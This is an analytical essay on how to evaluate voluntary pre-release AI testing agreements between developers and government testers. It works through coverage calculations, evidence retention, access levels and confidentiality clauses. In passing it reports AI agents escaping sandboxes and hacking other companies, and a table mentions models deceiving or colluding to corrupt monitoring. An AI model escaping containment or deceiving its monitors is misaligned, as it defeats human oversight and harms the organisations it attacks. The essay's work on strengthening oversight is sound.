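# Evaluating voluntary pre-deployment AI testing agreements when developers control the data and choose the testers

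## What these agreements are and what it means to evaluate one

Under a voluntary testing agreement, an AI developer lets outside testers examine a model, usually before release, although no law requires it to. The testers may be government institutes or non-profit organisations. The American government's tester is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since the autumn of 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), dates from November 2023. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the most capable models are.

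Neither institute can compel a developer to submit a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the centre's tasks. In Britain, the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in an answer on 28 October 2025 that UK AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

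Developers and testers normally use the word "evaluation" for a test in which someone gives a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, and scores the results. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, reports more than 40 completed evaluations of this kind. Auditors and policy researchers use the same word for judging whether a programme serves its purpose. An auditor who evaluates a testing agreement wants to know whether it makes dangerous releases rarer, or at least better understood. The evaluator is the body that makes this judgement, and it needs quite different evidence from the tester's.

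Good tests can take place under a bad agreement. If a developer submits only its weaker models, or hands over a strong one a few days before a launch it will not postpone, even flawless testing may have no effect. An agreement can also work, at least in principle, when testers find nothing, because a developer that expects outside testing may repair a model beforehand. A count of 40 CAISI evaluations is consistent with either case. It indicates that CAISI has done a lot of testing, but it would be more informative alongside the number of models the agreements were supposed to cover.

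### One test from start to finish

During training, a developer saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and a test begins when the developer offers one to the tester. Training may continue afterwards, so the public may get a later checkpoint than the one the tester saw.

The developer also decides the access level, which is how much of the model and the company the tester can see. Access ranges from typing questions and reading answers, as a customer would, to examining the model's internals, reading its logs and talking to the staff who built it. Access matters most for testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gave the example of an agent that books a flight but makes a serious mistake along the way. A tester who checks only that the booking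 went through will miss the mistake, because catching it requires the record of every step.

Safeguards are also part of the access level. A public model will usually refuse to help with a chemical weapon, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Developers therefore "frequently" supply CAISI with models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The press release gives no count, which an evaluator would want because tests with and without full safeguards measure different things.

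The developer also influences the test dates, because it knows its own launch plans and can choose whether to fit the test into them. A tester with three days will probably run whatever it has ready, whereas in three weeks it could build new tasks and follow up odd results.

The tester takes over only at this point. CAISI concentrates on what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its examples. Staff from other parts of the government may take part, and they send feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of interagency experts. The American agreements also allow tests in classified environments. UK AISI's first published results, in its *Fourth progress report*, covered cyber abilities, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and models' ability to act autonomously.

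The findings go back to the developer as advice. In 2024 the American institute planned to collaborate with the British one in giving "feedback" on possible safety improvements. By 2026 NIST used the phrase "voluntary product improvements". Narayan similarly said on 28 April 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the British institute assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations.

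The developer again decides what happens next. It can retrain the model, add a filter, narrow the launch, or release the model as planned. It also decides how much of the testing to describe in its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards at release. The card therefore describes a process in which the developer also chose the checkpoint, the access and the timetable. This doesn't imply bad faith, because even a scrupulous developer has to make these choices when a voluntary agreement gives nobody else the power to make them.

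Both institutes also do some testing after release. Testers need less permission once a model is public, but they still depend on the developer for anything an ordinary user cannot see.

### How the agreements developed

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* commits them to internal and external security testing before release, with independent experts doing part of it. These commitments did not yet include an agreement between a developer and a particular tester. In November 2023, at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park, developers went further and agreed to let governments test unreleased models.

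The first American agreements with a named tester came on 29 August 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of what two parties intend to do, normally without the force of a contract. Each memorandum would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The British government signed its own memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI that July.

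In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements. By then it had renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An evaluator who relies on the 2024 announcement is therefore using terms that the parties have since replaced.

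The executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to a model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it "to other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer who offers two days is within the terms. The partners get the model early, so the public launch may come later still. If a developer plans to release a model to partners on 1 October and to everyone else on 20 October, the government's access could start as early as 1 September or as late as the end of September. The usual short version of the order leaves out these details. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), for example, described 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

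The invitation is also limited to "covered frontier models", a label that the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) assigns based on a classified test of cyber capabilities. A model with alarming knowledge of biology but modest hacking skills would presumably not qualify. The order put the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of designing the framework and gave the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, a consulting role. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported in October that CAISI does have some part in the resulting framework. Under one subsection, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

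Officials finished the framework by their deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as a set of voluntary cybersecurity assessments. Few other details are available because the White House did not publish the framework, a decision that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called "baffling" in Fortune (2026).

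Fortune also described an episode that makes it less clear how voluntary these agreements are. In June the government put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they returned. Export control is a legal power separate from CAISI's agreements, but a developer that has watched this happen to a competitor may welcome government testers for reasons not written in any memorandum. When such a developer cooperates, it is hard to know how much the agreement contributed.

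The latest agreement is the accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It differs somewhat from the memoranda because each company undertakes to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, the government appoints none. By early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

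### Who has evaluated them so far

An audit office would be the natural evaluator because it has trained staff, routinely asks for documents and has some distance from the ministry that signed the agreement. Yet neither the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) nor Britain's National Audit Office appears to have published a review of either institute's agreements. The GAO has published reports on related subjects. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) described how commercial developers try to build and deploy generative AI responsibly. Its sources included model cards and white papers provided by the developers themselves, which are reasonable evidence of what developers claim to do but weak evidence that they do it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counted 94 government-wide AI requirements in federal laws, orders and guidance. These requirements apply to government bodies, so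 the count is of little use for evaluating an agreement between a government body and a company.

Parliament has come closer to evaluating one of these agreements. In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up suggestions that UK AISI had been unable to access unreleased models, despite what the companies had agreed at Bletchley. The first technical results the institute announced, shortly before that month's Seoul summit, came from models that were already public. This only suggests a lack of access, since the institute might have tested unreleased models without saying so. According to Computer Weekly, the committee asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested before release, what kind of testing it had done, what it had found in summary, and whether the developers had changed anything as a result. It also wanted the next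 government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the reasons given.

A full evaluation would start from questions close to those, but they have proved hard to get answered. As Secretary of State, Peter Kyle promised in *Letter AI Security Institute* to keep both Houses of Parliament informed of the institute's work. But in January 2026 a member asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind had given it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers do release a total, but it was "over 30 models" in both October 2025 and April 2026, so outsiders cannot tell how many more models the institute tested in those six months.

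American legislators have mostly asked for documents. MeriTalk reported that on 3 August 2026 five Democratic senators requested an unclassified account of the administration's policy on limiting access to advanced models and argued that a proper process needs a statute. They complained mainly about unpredictability and secondarily about the quality of the testing. In the same month, Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

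Campaign groups have had the same problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, was signed by 28 organisations, from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold parts of the framework for security reasons and asked it to release the rest. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The signatories could not assess the framework itself because they had not been allowed to read it. Academic and independent researchers are usually in the same position and work from announcements, system cards and whatever the testers publish.

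### The four questions

People still judge these agreements, often in a single sentence. On 20 May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that UK AISI's pre-release analysis "did not prevent Grok's production of over 3 million sexualised images", according to Westminster Brief. Dodds cited the episode, which involved xAI's model Grok, as an argument for mandatory vetting. She may be right, but her evidence doesn't count for or against the voluntary arrangement without four more pieces of information, which most claims about these agreements, including favourable ones, also lack.

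One question is about design: what the parties promised, for which models and against which harms, and whether those promises could have achieved the purpose even if everybody kept them. The areas in UK AISI's first published results did not include sexualised images. If the arrangement with xAI, whatever its terms, also left them out, then the images reveal a gap in its scope, and better testing within that scope would not have helped. Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn raised a design question about the American arrangements too. He asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up their own evaluation systems or hiring outside evaluators.

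An evaluator also needs to know who holds the records of a test and who is free to publish them. Checking Dodds's claim would require knowing whether UK AISI tested the version of Grok that made the images and what the institute told xAI. The institute and the company know this, but the minister had declined in January to say even whether xAI had given early access to its latest model.

Selection also complicates evaluation. The developer decides whether to take part and which checkpoint to offer, and it often picks the tester too. Developers that volunteer may already have been more careful than others, so a good record among participants may be weak evidence of the agreement's effect. A bad episode at one company may also be weak evidence about the others.

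The hardest question is attribution, or what changed because of the agreement. There is nothing to compare the three million images to, so testing might have prevented a larger number or had no effect on image generation. The lack of a comparison also weakens claims of success. If a developer strengthens a model's safeguards after a government test, the test may be the reason, but the developer's own staff may already have found the fault, or the developer may have been responding to June's export controls.

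## Establish what was promised and which models are covered

To judge whether a developer kept a voluntary testing agreement, an evaluator first needs a version of the agreement specific enough that the developer could have broken it. Almost any behaviour would satisfy a promise to "work with outside experts on safety". An evaluator who goes straight to the test results will end up comparing them with whatever readers assume the parties promised, and those assumptions differ.

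### Coding the text

The evaluator codes a testing agreement, which means sorting its contents into fixed categories. They copy out each clause and record who must do what, by when, for which models, with what proof, and with what consequence for failure. They also record the exact verb, because "will" and "may" create different duties, and the date of the version, because parties revise these agreements, as CAISI and its partners had done by May 2026.

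An invented clause might read, "Developers will give the tester early access to major models." This firmly commits the developer to act, but it gives no date, no definition of "major", no form of proof and no consequence for a breach. A developer that hands over one model the day before its launch has arguably complied. A stricter clause might oblige the developer to hand over the version it intends to release at least 21 days before launch, for every model above a stated score on a named test, and to publish the handover date. A handover 12 days before launch would then be a breach that an outsider could discover. The stricter clause could still be badly designed, because 21 days may be too short or the named test may miss the dangerous models, but the evaluator can now judge the design separately from the developer's compliance.

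When an agreement omits a date or definition, reviewers should leave that field blank rather than guess what the parties meant, because the omission is itself a finding. It also helps to have two people code the text separately, since the developer and the tester will probably also disagree about a clause that two careful readers code differently.

### The wording of the White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a convenient text to practise on because it is only 308 words long, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

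It centers on four "layers of controls and audits". Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

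The companies introduce the layers with a weak commitment, in a sentence that begins "we believe each company should implement". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, an author who negotiated agreements at CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues that a government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can falsify them. This seems right about that sentence, since a company could implement nothing without showing that its chief executive believed otherwise. The author finds the firmer "will" only near the end, where the companies undertake to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

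However, the objection is a little too harsh on the document as a whole. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a closing sentence in which the signatories call the controls and audits critical and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a commitment, though it lacks a date and details. A fair coder would probably record the four layers as weakly worded commitments and note the conflict between "should" and "committed".

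Press summaries are a poor substitute for the accord's text. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* wrote that the document "mandates" the layers and that companies "are required to" carry them out, which is much stronger than the wording it went on to quote. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reported that the companies had committed to embedding outside experts who could blow the whistle. In the quoted wording of the third layer, companies only "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording doesn't specify where the auditor works or whom the auditor may tell. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had backed embedded evaluators earlier in September, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. An evaluator who wants to hold either company to that idea should cite the company's own statement rather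 than the accord.

A larger gap, which the commentary mostly did not discuss, is that none of the accord's four layers obliges a company to let an outsider test a model before release. The outside auditor reviews the company's procedures, assessing whether its "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A signatory could therefore honour the whole accord without taking part in pre-deployment testing.

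### The foreign-investment test

By law, any conditions CFIUS imposes on a foreign investment must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former negotiator in Homeland Security News Wire proposed the same standard for the accord. It suits testing agreements well because a clause can meet one part of the standard and fail the others, as the clause on outside auditors does.

A clause is effective if complying with it would reduce the risk. An audit confirming that controls work "as intended" gives little assurance if the controls were designed to do little, and the accord lets the company decide what they should do. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* noted that the accord contains no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The governance researcher Luiza Jarovsky, quoted in Nautilus, complained that "alignment" and "robust internal controls" are not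 defined and that no way to measure them is proposed. According to AI Central, every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, in which case a company could comply without changing its practices.

The verification commitment is slightly easier to check, because an outsider could confirm whether a company has an outside auditor if the company named the firm. The quality of the audit is harder to check, because the auditor's reports go to the board committee and no clause requires anyone to publish them.

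For the clause to be monitorable, somebody would have to track compliance over time. The National Law Review pointed out that the accord gives no federal agency that role. Trump suggested to reporters that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but the committee is not one of the four layers.

The accord has no penalties, but there may still be a legal way to enforce it. In WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies pointed to the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against deceptive business practices. When a company publicly commits to something and then doesn't do it, the commission can treat the commitment as a deception. Mehta called this the primary enforcement mechanism he knew of. It presumably works best against definite promises, so the vague verbs matter here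 too. A lawyer would find it much easier to show that a company had no outside auditor than that its controls were not "robust".

### Comparison with the other agreements

The table compares the accord with three other American texts. It has no column for consequences because none of the published wording specifies a penalty for a breach.

| Text | Who does what | By when | Which models | Proof |
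|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Companies test models themselves and with outside experts | Before public release | Models more powerful than a stated comparison | Public reports on capabilities and safety |
| CAISI agreements, as NIST announced them in May 2026 | CAISI tests models that developers provide | Before and after release, with no minimum period | No definition | None |
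| Executive order of June 2026 | Developers may give the government access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Models that the NSA designates | None in the order |
| Accord of September 2026 | Each company "should" have an outsider assess its controls | No date | "Frontier models", without a definition | Reports to a board committee |

The oldest of these texts is the most specific about outside testing. But a blank means different things in different rows. The accord is a complete public document, so if it gives no deadline, the parties did not agree on one. The CAISI row is based on a press release, and the memoranda behind it may well contain dates and definitions. The order left details to the unpublished testing framework.

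The British government signed public memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. Their titles refer to "AI opportunities", and they cover the use of AI in public services as well as security research. An evaluator should therefore code only the clauses about UK AISI's work, and should not treat a signature on such a broad document as a promise to submit any particular model. Narayan's answers to Parliament supply few of the missing details.

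### How researchers have scored developers

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to check developers against the wording of their commitments. It splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its flaws, became three indicators: whether the company did it internally, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered all the risks that the commitment lists. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 signatories. A company got the point for an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that its main model or general practice met that indicator.

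The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 4. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that followed in September. This gap may be due more to which companies signed early than to any effect of the commitments.

Average scores were lowest for protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft. The paper gives this average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the rest of the data better. Eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the 16 companies could have earned at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

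The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgment. The two researchers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, whereas two people assigning points at random, at the rate of the final average, would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, including phrases such as "protecting children" that were too broad to judge. The researchers settled the disputed scores by discussion, but this did not make the wording any clearer.

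The more serious weakness is that the rubric measures disclosure. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or it may have kept the promise and published nothing. That would often be allowed, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and for weight security there are decent reasons not to publish. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had earlier asked the first seven signatories what they had done. Six replied, but their replies were also the companies' own accounts.

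Points can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that make no such models got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. An evaluator should put "not applicable" in its own category and leave those companies out of the average.

A second example concerns testing agreements. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, and they got it for signing memoranda that permit the US AI Safety Institute to access models. The score did not depend on whether the institute received a given model, or in what state.

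In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored companies' promises without trying to check their conduct. A safety framework is a company's own policy for managing catastrophic risks, and twelve companies had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers marked each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave fewer marks for "we may consider" than for "we will", and the accord's verbs should be scored in much the same way.

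Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice. But a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would score 54%, so firmer promises were possible. The researchers belong to SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. They disclosed this and published their reasons for every score so that others can check them.

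Scoring documents produces some odd rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explained that Google DeepMind's framework relied more on discretionary phrases and that AI Lab Watch also counted things like published research. Both rankings could be right, but a legislator who sees only one could easily misread it as a ranking of how safely the companies behave.

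A document score can miss whether a company kept its commitments and whether it later changed them. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where such results normally appear. The score credits that commitment whether or not xAI keeps it. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, but the final version, published in August 2025, no longer contained them. A coder who had saved only the final version would not have found the thresholds that Grok 4 exceeded.

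### Calculating coverage

A developer can keep every clause of an agreement and still leave most of its models untested, if the clauses apply to few of them. Compliance scores do not measure this. For indicators that concerned a model, Wang and colleagues looked at each company's main model, so a company could earn full marks for red-teaming even if nobody had red-teamed its others. An evaluator therefore needs to calculate coverage, which is the number of models tested as the agreement intended divided by the number of relevant models.

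Suppose a developer releases 10 models in a year, and seven meet the agreement's definition of a covered model. The developer submits five of the seven. The tester examines all five, but only four in the version later released to the public. Coverage is 4/7, or 57%, under the agreement and 4/10, or 40%, over all releases. An evaluator should report both figures, because 4/7 measures how well the parties carried out the agreement, while 4/10 also reflects how narrowly it defines a covered model. Even with these figures, the developer could truthfully announce that testers examined every model it submitted.

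The definition of a covered model can matter more than anything the tester does. The White House commitments of July 2023 applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". When eight more companies signed in September, the wording instead compared each new model with the most advanced one the company itself had produced. A company well behind its rivals might have had no covered models for years under the July wording, whereas the September wording covers each new flagship. Both versions leave out a smaller model that falls short of the company's best, however many people use it. If only three of the ten releases in the example beat the developer's previous best, the denominator falls from seven to three, and the developer can reach 100% by testing those three models.

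Outsiders cannot calculate what share of covered models was tested before release under the current American arrangements, because they cannot tell how many models are covered. The NSA's criteria for coverage are classified, and the accord does not define a frontier model. The number of models tested before release is also uncertain. CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations may include several evaluations of one model, and NIST also described assessments after release as part of the work.

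Late access lowers coverage when the tester gets a model without enough time to test it. Suppose the agreement in the example requires 14 days and the tester had only three days with one of the four models. Coverage drops to 3/7, or 43%. If an agreement sets no minimum period, no handover counts as late, and coverage stays at an inflated 57%. The evaluator can then set a minimum, ideally by asking testers how long their standard tests take, and report coverage with and without it. This is necessary for the June order, which sets only a maximum of 30 days. Even the full 30 days would be too short for a six-week study. NIST's announcement mentions no case of late access to CAISI, but it gives neither handover dates nor launch dates for any of the 40 evaluations.

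In the example, the count drops from five models to four because the developer trained one model further between testing and launch, so the test results may no longer describe what the public got. Small changes may be harmless, but others could add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard, and the tester can't know which without testing again. It is therefore worth recording the version tested, the version released and what the developer changed in between, and agreeing beforehand which changes require a new test.

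A tested model can also differ from the released one in its safeguards. NIST announced that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. An evaluator can account for this by calculating coverage separately for capabilities and safeguards. Suppose that all four models in the example had the same weights as the released versions, but three came without safeguards. Coverage is still 4/7 (57%) for capabilities, but only 1/7 (14%) for safeguards. If the agreement promised both kinds of test, reporting only the 57% would hide a large gap in safeguard testing.

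Internal use is harder to count, because an agreement that applies "before release" may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as Nautilus reported. A count of releases would omit such a model, even though the company can still run it internally. Harm can also occur before a launch. Sanger described a summer in which AI agents escaped their sandboxes (closed-off computer environments meant to contain them) and hacked into other companies. If the developer in the example also used two equally powerful models only internally, coverage of its powerful models would be 4/9, or 44%. Testers can evaluate such models, as CAISI has done with some that remain unreleased. The agreement would have to tie the testing deadline to first internal use, and California's law on safety frameworks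 already extends to internal deployment.

Companies that never signed are missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction unless the evaluator adds them. Stelling and colleagues found that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published frameworks. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had signed but not published. Only those six broke a promise, but all eight companies were missing from the scores. The American lists also differ. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five developers whose agreements NIST had announced by May.

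To measure coverage of the whole industry, the evaluator has to choose a capability level and count every model above it, from any developer. If a second developer outside the agreement releases five comparable models, coverage in the example falls from 4/7 (57%) to 4/12 (33%). Removing the one late handover from the numerator and adding the two internal models to the denominator lowers it to 3/14 (21%). The first developer's conduct is the same in the 57% and 33% cases, so it would be unfair to blame it for the difference. But a government that wants to know how many powerful models reach the public untested needs the lower figure.

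## Find out who holds the evidence and who may publish it

Outsiders rarely have the records needed to calculate coverage, and those who have them may not be free to share them. Each piece of evidence is worth tracing before the evaluation begins, because some evidence may no longer exist by the end.

### An inventory of the evidence

The table below is an inventory for an invented agreement between one developer and one tester. A real inventory would need the same columns, with a blank wherever nobody can supply the answer.

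| Evidence | Who creates it | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who may see it | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tested | Developer | Developer, until it needs the storage | Tester, during the test | Developer |
| Test transcripts | Tester | Tester, for 90 days | Tester and developer | Tester, with the developer's consent |
| Safeguard settings | Developer | Developer, no stated period | Tester, on request | Developer |
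| Tester's report | Tester | Both, indefinitely | Tester and developer | Tester, after the developer reviews a draft |
| Developer's response | Developer | Developer, no stated period | Developer | Developer |
| Usage and incident logs after release | Developer | Developer, for 90 days | Developer | Developer |

Suppose an audit office begins its review a year after the test. By then the tester has deleted the transcripts and the developer has deleted its logs from the launch. If the developer has also deleted the checkpoint, nobody can repeat the test. The auditors can read the tester's report, but they can't check how the tester scored any of the answers. Both parties kept to the agreement, but its retention periods were too short for an audit. An evaluator who expects to review an agreement should therefore ask both parties, before the first test, to keep the records until the review is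 over.

Developers have good reason not to hand out copies of a checkpoint, since anyone who steals a copy has the model. A developer can instead record the checkpoint's cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the file and changes if any part of the file does. If the released weights produce the same hash, they are the weights the tester examined, assuming someone trustworthy computed both hashes.

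A model with the same weights can behave differently in two products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the settings that matter: the model's standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the rules that send some requests to a different model. The inventory's entry for safeguard settings should cover all of these for both the test and the release.

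The developer's response is the easiest piece of evidence to overlook, because it may exist only as messages between staff. Unless the agreement asks for a dated reply to each finding, the evaluator may later be unable to tell whether anybody acted on the tester's report.

### What each access level can support

Brundage and colleagues sort outside assessments into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on a combination of access, time and method. At the lowest level, testers mostly have black-box access, meaning they send inputs and read outputs. White-box access extends to the model's weights and internal calculations, and gray-box access falls between the two. The table summarizes their scheme.

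| Level | Typical access and duration | A conclusion it could support | What testers could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several checkpoints and a little internal information, for a few weeks or months | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
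| AAL-2, moderate | Gray-box access, samples of logs, safety documents and staff interviews, for months | Testers reproduced the company's own capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in anything they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any decision, for several years | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves collusion |
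| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, continuously | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An evaluator can use the scheme to check claims in a system card. For example, a developer might write that independent experts confirmed its release procedure works, when those experts had three weeks of black-box access. That claim needs AAL-2 evidence, but the testing provides AAL-1 evidence at best, and testers at that level largely take the company's statements at face value.

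Limited access weakens reassuring findings much more than alarming ones. If a tester gets a model to write working attack code through an ordinary customer interface, that is enough to show the model can do it. But a tester who fails to get the code may just have prompted the model badly. Switching off the safeguards helps, but AAL-1 already includes this, so CAISI's work with reduced safeguards doesn't by itself indicate that developers gave it deeper access.

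Most testers had only black-box access at the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, although developers had let some government institutes read internal documents and the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 assessment might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 assessment $1 million or more. CAISI's entire allocation, which the Associated Press put at $10 million a year, would therefore pay for at most ten AAL-2 assessments. A government tester's costs differ from a private auditor's, but it seems unlikely that many of CAISI's 40 evaluations went far beyond AAL-1.

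The levels are a proposal, and some contributors to the paper have an interest in the outcome. Several work for testers, including the non-profit METR, whose review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks is one of the few existing assessments that the paper counts as AAL-1. The levels are still useful to an evaluator, who can apply them without accepting the paper's case for a much larger auditing industry.

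### Confidentiality clauses and draft review

A tester may have good evidence but be unable to publish it. Developers normally give testers non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, and Brundage and colleagues found that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. They also found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. Some system cards mention outside testers without naming them, so an evaluator doesn't know whom to ask.

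The most important clauses are the confidentiality clause, which restricts what the tester may disclose, and the draft-review clause, which lets the developer read the tester's report before publication. A draft-review clause may only let the developer point out factual errors, with the tester deciding what to correct. It may also let the developer remove trade secrets, or it may forbid publication without the developer's consent. The phrase "subject to review" could describe any of these arrangements, so the evaluator needs to see the clause itself.

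Requiring developers' consent to publish can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a tester examines ten models and finds serious problems in four. The developers agree to publish the six clean reports and one of the other four. Readers then see problems in one report out of seven, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%.

Milder review can also change what readers learn. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct mistakes, and expect them to fix some problems before the auditor publishes. This is good for safety, but the final report may then describe the repaired model and omit the fault. An evaluator should ask for the draft the developer received and compare it with the published version.

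Some confidentiality is legitimate, because internal documents can contain trade secrets or personal data, and export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a shortened or redacted report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. They also point to mergers, where a "clean team" reads a competitor's sensitive files but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

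If the contract is secret, the evaluator can still ask the tester whether the developer can block publication, whether it has ever done so, and whether the tester may disclose that a test took place. If the tester cannot answer even these narrow questions, that reveals something about the contract, though what the evaluator can infer from silence is a separate problem.

### How the American government came to withhold its evidence

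Governments, as well as developers, can keep results from the public. In 2026 the American government withheld a good deal of evidence while OpenAI was publicly asking for a stronger CAISI.

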